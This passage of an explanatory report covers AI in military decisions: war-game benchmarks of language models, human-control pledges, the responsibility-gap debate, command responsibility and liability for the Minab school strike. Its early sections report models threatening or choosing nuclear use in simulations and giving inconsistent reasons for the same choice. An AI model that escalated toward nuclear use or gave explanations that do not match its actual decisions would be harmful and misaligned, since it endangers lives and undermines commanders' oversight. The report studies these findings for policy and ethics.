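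In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these tests, collecting about 380,000 answers from eight models to expert-written questions. Of the 151 basic scenarios, 76 were about escalation. The models rarely chose to use nuclear weapons, but they threatened to do so in 8 to 22 percent of answers. Their advice was also too inconsistent to be much help to a commander. When a model was asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 percent of cases, and in 24 percent it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

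Part of the gap between these tests comes from how they count nuclear use. In Payne's tournament, the two sides made about 31 choices in an average game. If each choice independently had a 2 percent chance of being nuclear, nearly half of the games would include at least one nuclear strike. The rest presumably comes from the rewards and the pressure of a long contest.

All of these models already have successors, but newer models have not reliably been more restrained. The 2023 version of GPT-4 never used nuclear weapons in the simulations by Rivera and colleagues, while GPT-5.2 often did in Payne's. The games were different, so this does not show that models are getting worse.

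Human players can escalate in war games too, so a model's high rate of nuclear use means little until people have played the same game. The tests by Payne, Drinkall, Touchent and Jensen's team had no human players for comparison. However, Rivera and colleagues say that humans in similar games tend to be more careful than their models were, and Jensen and colleagues cite a simulated crisis between the United States and China in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. Those experts knew that nobody would die, so their caution in a game is only a rough guide to what they would do in a war.

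### What governments have promised

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised, in varying terms, to leave any decision to use nuclear weapons to people: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. Israel and North Korea have not. India's delegate repeated the principle at the United Nations in October 2026, saying that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026).

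These are statements of policy, and the same governments have resisted a broader text. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, possibly because the resolution covers whole systems, while the national pledges cover only the decision to use the weapons. Such resolutions do not bind governments.

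Treaty talks have not produced a shared commitment either. The May 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement on nuclear weapons, ended without consensus, according to UA.News' *UN Committee Backs Japan’s Nuclear Disarmament Resolution* (2026). In early December the 75 parties to a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states boycotted the meeting, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

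The national pledges would not have kept a person in Petrov's job. He had no power to launch weapons, only to say whether a warning was real. A government could give that task to software while a president still made the final decision, and the president might have a few minutes to judge a warning that no person had checked. The parties to the ban treaty mentioned early-warning systems in their declaration, but the states that operate them for nuclear weapons were not there to sign it.

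## Who answers for a machine's decision

If software assessed missile warnings, it could pass on a false one, and a president might launch missiles in response. The president would answer for the launch, but it is less clear who would answer for the warning. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for a harm that no person can fairly answer for. Some think the possibility of such gaps is reason enough to keep machines out of decisions to kill.

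Their argument works best against weapons much more independent than any system described so far. In the Vincennes, Patriot and Minab cases, several people could have answered for what happened, but their superiors seldom required them to.

### Finding the best option and answering for it

People choose an optimising program's objective and the limits on what it may do. If an engineer reverses the objective, the same program finds the worst permitted action just as effectively as it found the best. For example, a program that can find the airstrike needing the least fuel could also find the one needing the most. A program's performance is therefore not evidence that its objective was worth pursuing.

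An officer could propose the same airstrike as a machine, but could also object to the aim, defend the strike to people who disagree, and take the blame if it was a bad one.

Language models blur part of this difference. A model that works from a commander's written intent has to interpret it, and that interpretation sets part of the objective. The model will also give reasons when asked, but they may not reliably predict what it will do next. In the triage research, Llama 2 gave different reasons for the same choice.

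The difference between a human commander and a program is still clear when it comes to blame. After a bad strike, engineers can retrain or delete the program, which may prevent another one, but the families of the dead would hardly accept that as somebody answering for the strike.

Everyday language can obscure who is responsible for a machine's decision. *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* collects remarks by philosophers that driverless cars "make life and death decisions" and that weapons "choose their own targets". It points out that making decisions and choices is a key part of being an agent. If such remarks are literally true, the machine could be to blame. Otherwise, some person made the decision.

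### The argument for a responsibility gap

*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* traces the idea of a responsibility gap to a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias. When an ordinary machine goes wrong, people hold its designers, owners or operators responsible because those people control how it works. Matthias argued that this no longer seems right for a machine that learns from experience. In his view, people must either accept that such machines will do things for which nobody can answer, or give up the benefits of using them.

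This rests on the principle that we can fairly blame people only for events they could to some extent predict and control. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* notes that the gap Matthias described is therefore a gap in blame. Someone could still have had a duty to prevent the harm, or owe an explanation for it.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to war. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The machine has not made a mistake. It might have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks whom we should try, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

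1. An army fights justly only if someone can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. When an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can answer for what it does.
3. The designers cannot answer for the bombing, because they built the machine to learn and act in ways they could not foresee.
4. The commander cannot answer for it, because ordering the machine into action did not give the commander control over what it then chose.
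5. The machine cannot answer for it, because nobody can punish a machine.
6. So nobody can answer for such deaths, and it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow argues that having someone answer for killings in war is the minimum respect we owe our enemies. If nobody accepts responsibility for killing them, he says, we treat them "like vermin". Their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why. The requirement also has a practical purpose, because nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifying the people who committed them. He accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody could justly answer, but he objects to weapons that typically cause such deaths. He thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly for the same reason.

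Simpson and Müller (2015) summarise the rest of the argument about punishment in *Just War and Robots' Killings*. Punishing a robot would make sense only if it could suffer and have its desires frustrated. The life of such a robot would probably matter morally too, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would still put a life that matters at risk.

An army could insist that the commander answer for everything. Sparrow objects that this would sometimes make officers entirely responsible for actions "over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher, 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*).

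Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than its title suggests. He says that weapons that find their own way to a target raise no new ethical questions, and that requiring a person to approve each attack avoids the problem for the time being. He expects militaries to drop this safeguard as battles speed up. The Patriot crews' switch to automatic fire against Scuds in 1991 is the kind of change he had in mind.

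The most doubtful step is the claim that nobody else can answer for an autonomous agent. This is plausible for an agent that acts on its own values, but much less plausible for a program that is merely hard to predict, and the systems in this report's cases are at most hard to predict. Matthias's argument requires only unpredictability, but its conclusion is weaker because he leaves open whether we should accept the responsibility gap. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's argument and holds that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle.

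### Commanders who accept the risk

Simpson and Müller think that the people who deploy a nearly autonomous weapon remain responsible for what it does. Sparrow had compared such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully and too young to bear full responsibility themselves. Simpson and Müller think the comparison supports their view instead. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and made them fight, and nobody doubts that Kony and his lieutenants are responsible for the resulting deaths. Likewise, someone who lets a learner drive alone is negligent, however close the learner is to passing the test.

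Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already solves the problem because it distributes responsibility among people at different levels.

This reply holds when people knew, or should have known, that a weapon was unreliable. The Army's early studies found the Patriot's automatic mode too brittle for use against aircraft, so the officials who later let crews rely on it in crowded airspace accepted a known risk. They could answer for that decision even if they did not control any particular shot.

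The case for blaming a commander is weaker when nobody was careless. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* describes a case in which everyone involved does what they can to foresee failures, but the weapon still attacks unlawfully because its software interacts with its surroundings in an unexpected way. Unlike someone who hands a learner driver the keys, a commander who insisted on thorough testing could not fairly be blamed, but would still have a duty to investigate the attack and explain it.

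### Deaths that are nobody's fault

Simpson and Müller accept that some deaths would be nobody's fault, and argue that societies already live with this. In their example, an engineer builds a bridge to the required standard and it collapses after a storm expected only once in 300 years. They argue that the deaths are tragic but nobody is to blame, because making the bridge stronger would have wasted money that could do more good elsewhere.

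This does not mean that nobody made a decision. If the bridge is meant to last 100 years, the chance of at least one such storm during its life is

1 − (1 − 1/300)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.28

Whoever approved the standard accepted a 28 percent chance that the bridge would face conditions it was not built for. That may have been reasonable, but someone should be able to defend the decision. Simpson and Müller call the required reliability the "tolerance level" and conclude that governments are responsible for regulating how companies design and make autonomous weapons.

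Their other example is a malaria drug that causes hallucinations in a few patients. If regulators allow this in one patient in 1,000, a single case cannot show whether the drug meets the standard. Similarly, if regulators allowed one unlawful attack in 1,000, a weapon that exactly met the standard would have an 18 percent chance of making at least one unlawful attack in its first 200. Investigators could not tell from one such attack whether the weapon was worse than its makers had promised.

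The comparison is weaker in one respect, because people cross bridges and take medicines for their own benefit, while villagers exposed to an autonomous weapon probably gain nothing from it and never agreed to the risk. Simpson and Müller recognise that such risks are hard to justify. Their main test is whether a weapon redistributes risk fairly, rather than whether someone is responsible for every death.

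Their reply also suits malfunctions better than it suits Sparrow's own example, in which the machine, unlike a storm, bombs surrendering soldiers on purpose. If a weapon could do that, a regulator who treated the bombing as part of an acceptable failure rate would miss what was wrong with it.

### People shoot the wrong targets too

Armies might owe civilians a safer machine even if nobody could answer for its mistakes. According to Simpson and Müller, the roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks armies may use killer robots so long as they cause fewer deaths than human soldiers would. Suppose that human soldiers would unlawfully kill 100 civilians in a campaign, and that investigators could identify who was responsible for 60 of the deaths. Machines would kill 40, and nobody could answer for any of those deaths. Sparrow's argument rules out the machines, and that would be hard to justify to the 60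 civilians they would have spared.

Sparrow's practical point is a partial answer. If nobody risks prosecution, commanders may become less careful about where they send the machines, and the number may rise above 40. In a later paper, *Robots and respect* (2016), Sparrow himself sets out an ethical case for allowing autonomous targeting in some settings.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of U.S. Army Rangers in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location, wounding two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

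Ramos had done most of what a careful officer could do, so he may not deserve much blame. He took responsibility anyway, and the wounded men knew whose decision it had been. This is some evidence against the idea that people can answer only for what they fully control. An officer who can answer for trusting a sniper's mistaken report can also answer for trusting a wrong sensor reading. But Ramos knew his men and had grounds for judging how far to trust them, while an officer using new software may have only the manufacturer's figures.

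Ramos thinks AI might have prevented the mistake by comparing the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. He still wants machines to inform such decisions, not make them, because ground combat requires people to judge intentions in confusing surroundings. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less clutter.

His mistake does not support this conclusion, because it was a failure of human judgement. His claim about clutter is also too confident, because the Patriot losses in 2003 happened in the sky. Machines may become more capable in city streets, and researchers could test this, but nobody has yet compared them with experienced soldiers in a way that justifies Arkin's assumption of fewer deaths. Missile interception comes closest to justifying it, because people are often too slow to intercept missiles at all.

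### Designing control so that someone can answer

Another approach is to prevent the gap by design. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control" over a system. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The second, tracing, requires that the system's actions lead back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and knows that others may hold them responsible for what it does.

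A system can meet these conditions without a person approving each action. Auto GCAS acts without the pilot's approval, but it follows limits that the pilot can adjust, and pilots know exactly what manoeuvre it will perform. The Patriot battery that shot down the F/A-18 fails the tracing condition because the officer who ordered the launchers to "ready" did not understand that the battery would then fire. The target list at Minab fails the tracking condition because it did not change when the building became a school.

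The conditions are more useful for deciding whether to deploy a system than for assigning blame afterwards, because learning that nobody understood the system does not settle whom to blame. An army might also meet the tracing condition on paper by having an officer sign for each system. Hawley, the psychologist who studied Patriot crews, doubts that people can reliably supervise complex automation at all. An officer who signed for a system that nobody could supervise would be a scapegoat, the outcome Sparrow objected to. The signature would not satisfy Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven either, since they require real understanding, but an army could obtain a signature much more easily than that understanding.

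### Why a machine is not a subordinate

Military law can already hold commanders liable for what others do. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, military commanders can be guilty of crimes committed by forces under their effective control. This applies if they knew, or should have known, that the forces were committing or about to commit the crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable steps to prevent them or to have the perpetrators investigated and prosecuted.

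Command responsibility fits autonomous weapons badly. *Command Responsibility in the Twenty-First Century* (Kastenberg, 2017) quotes a ruling by the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal that the superior must have effective control over "the persons committing the violations" and be able to prevent the crimes and punish the perpetrators. A commander can prevent a machine's attack by switching it off or restricting where it operates, but punishing the machine would be pointless.

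The more basic obstacle is that the doctrine requires a crime by the subordinate. Most war crimes require a guilty state of mind, such as intent, and no court is likely to find that a weapon had one. If the machine has committed no crime, the commander cannot be liable for failing to prevent one.

Lawyers could instead treat the machine as a weapon and its user as the attacker. A commander who knowingly sent a machine to kill surrendering soldiers would be guilty under the ordinary rules, but one who carelessly relied on a machine that then killed them might not be, because carelessness is usually not enough for a war crime. International criminal law therefore has its own gap, even if the machine is only a tool.

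The problem is greater in American military law, which does not list specific war crimes. *Strengthening American War Crimes Accountability* proposes adding such a list and formally adding command responsibility.

### What governments require of autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, concentrates on what people must do before using them. The January 2023 revision requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review some new weapons before development and again before use. Certain weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised ones that defend a base or ship against a mass attack. People who authorise or operate autonomous weapons must take appropriate care and follow the laws of war.

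The directive clearly gives these people duties but leaves them to judge what is "appropriate". Hawley's account of the Patriot suggests why this is a weakness. A commander could believe that an operator at a console was exercising judgement when the operator had neither the time nor the training to do so.

International rules are further off. On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, governments agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations on rules. The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. According to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, 128 countries have ratified the convention, and they decide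 by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

Governments at UN talks agreed to "develop" an international pact on autonomous weapons, choosing that word because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts who draft the instrument will also recommend whether it should bind governments. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty, and noted that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN vote in October.

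The Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people. Banning unpredictable weapons would address Matthias's and Sparrow's worry, because their arguments depend on weapons whose actions people cannot foresee. Governments would still have to agree on how to test whether a weapon is predictable enough, and the aviation examples showed that rare failures are hard to rule out.

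Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons might not have affected the strike on Minab. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines these weapons as systems that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human input. In the Minab strike, officers at Central Command set the missiles' coordinates using outdated data.

### Who could be liable for the strike on Minab

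At Minab, American missiles hit a school that the military's records still listed as part of a naval base. No autonomous weapon was involved, yet lawyers who have examined the strike have struggled to identify anyone a court would be likely to convict.

Many legal commentators think that the United States broke the laws of war when it struck the Minab school in Iran. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* argues that the military can hardly have done "everything feasible" to verify the target when its data on a fixed site were years out of date and public satellite images showed a school. American practice excuses mistakes based on a reasonable, good-faith belief, but a sincere belief can still be careless. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* adds that the school cannot count as incidental damage from an attack on the base, because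 the missiles were aimed at the school. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, points out that commanders who rely on intelligence services still have to assess the information, so they could not simply blame the intelligence agency.

Kumar (2026) writes in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* that a government owes full reparation for breaking the laws of war, even if no one is convicted. But Rona (2026) notes in *The Iranian School Strike* that not every violation is a war crime, and that individual guilt is much harder to establish.

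| Possible basis for liability | What someone would have to prove | How it applies to Minab |
|---|---|---|
| War crime, if intent is required | The attacker meant to strike a civilian object | Unlikely, because nobody seems to have known it was a school |
| War crime, if recklessness is enough | The attacker knowingly took an unjustified risk | The UN mission found reasonable grounds; the United States rejects its findings |
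| Command responsibility | A subordinate committed a crime that the commander knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish | Depends on first proving a subordinate's crime |
| Dereliction of duty under American military law | A service member knew of a duty, or should have, and negligently failed to perform it | The most realistic route, in Just Security's view |

Courts differ on whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. Kumar, of Human Rights Watch, cites rulings by the Yugoslavia tribunal that recklessly attacking civilians counts as wilful. In American military law, "willfully" generally means deliberately. An officer who acted recklessly could therefore be guilty of a war crime under the first standard but not the second. In April, more than 100 international law experts based in the United States said that the strike probably broke the law and could be a war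 crime if those responsible were reckless.

The UN's fact-finding mission concluded in September that they had been. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission also reported that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If so, somebody had recent information about the place, which makes it harder to excuse not noticing the school. It also fits poorly with anonymous officials' description of an old entry on a long list. Rona (2026) later commented in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

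Just Security doubts that command responsibility would apply, because commanders would have to have known of the violation or "consciously disregarded" clear information about it. The Rome Statute sets that test for civilian superiors but holds military commanders to a stricter "should have known" test, so this obstacle is smaller than Just Security suggests. A careless commander still has no crime to answer for, however, if the subordinates were only careless.

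According to Just Security, the principal moved the pupils to a prayer room after the first missile hit, and the next missile hit that room. If new evidence showed that officers had learned what the first missile struck before they launched the others, they could no longer say that they did not know about the school.

A charge of dereliction of duty does not require proof of intent, but it applies only to people in uniform. It might cover an officer who prepared the coordinates without checking the age of the data, but not a civilian analyst, an engineer at Palantir or the defense secretary who cut the civilian-harm teams. A military lawyer who reviewed the file would have found a lawful target described in it, which Just Security takes as a sign that the system failed rather than one person. Just Security also suggests that the Maven software could have "laundered" the error without causing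 it, by making an old entry look like fresh analysis.

Past cases give little reason to expect many punishments. Kumar notes that after American aircraft struck a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military found that some personnel had broken the laws of war and its own rules. It imposed minimal discipline and decided that the strikes were not war crimes because they were unintentional. The Pentagon's inquiry into Minab is administrative. According to another article in Just Security, such an inquiry is not a criminal investigation, but its investigators should refer any evidence of a crime to criminal investigators.

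President Trump said in June that "nobody" had purposefully attacked the school. This may be true, but it deals only with intent. Human Rights Watch argued in March that the strike "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". Sparrow thinks relatives of people killed in war are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were. The Pentagon could tell the families in Minab much of this by publishing its report, without convicting anyone, but it had not done so by late November.
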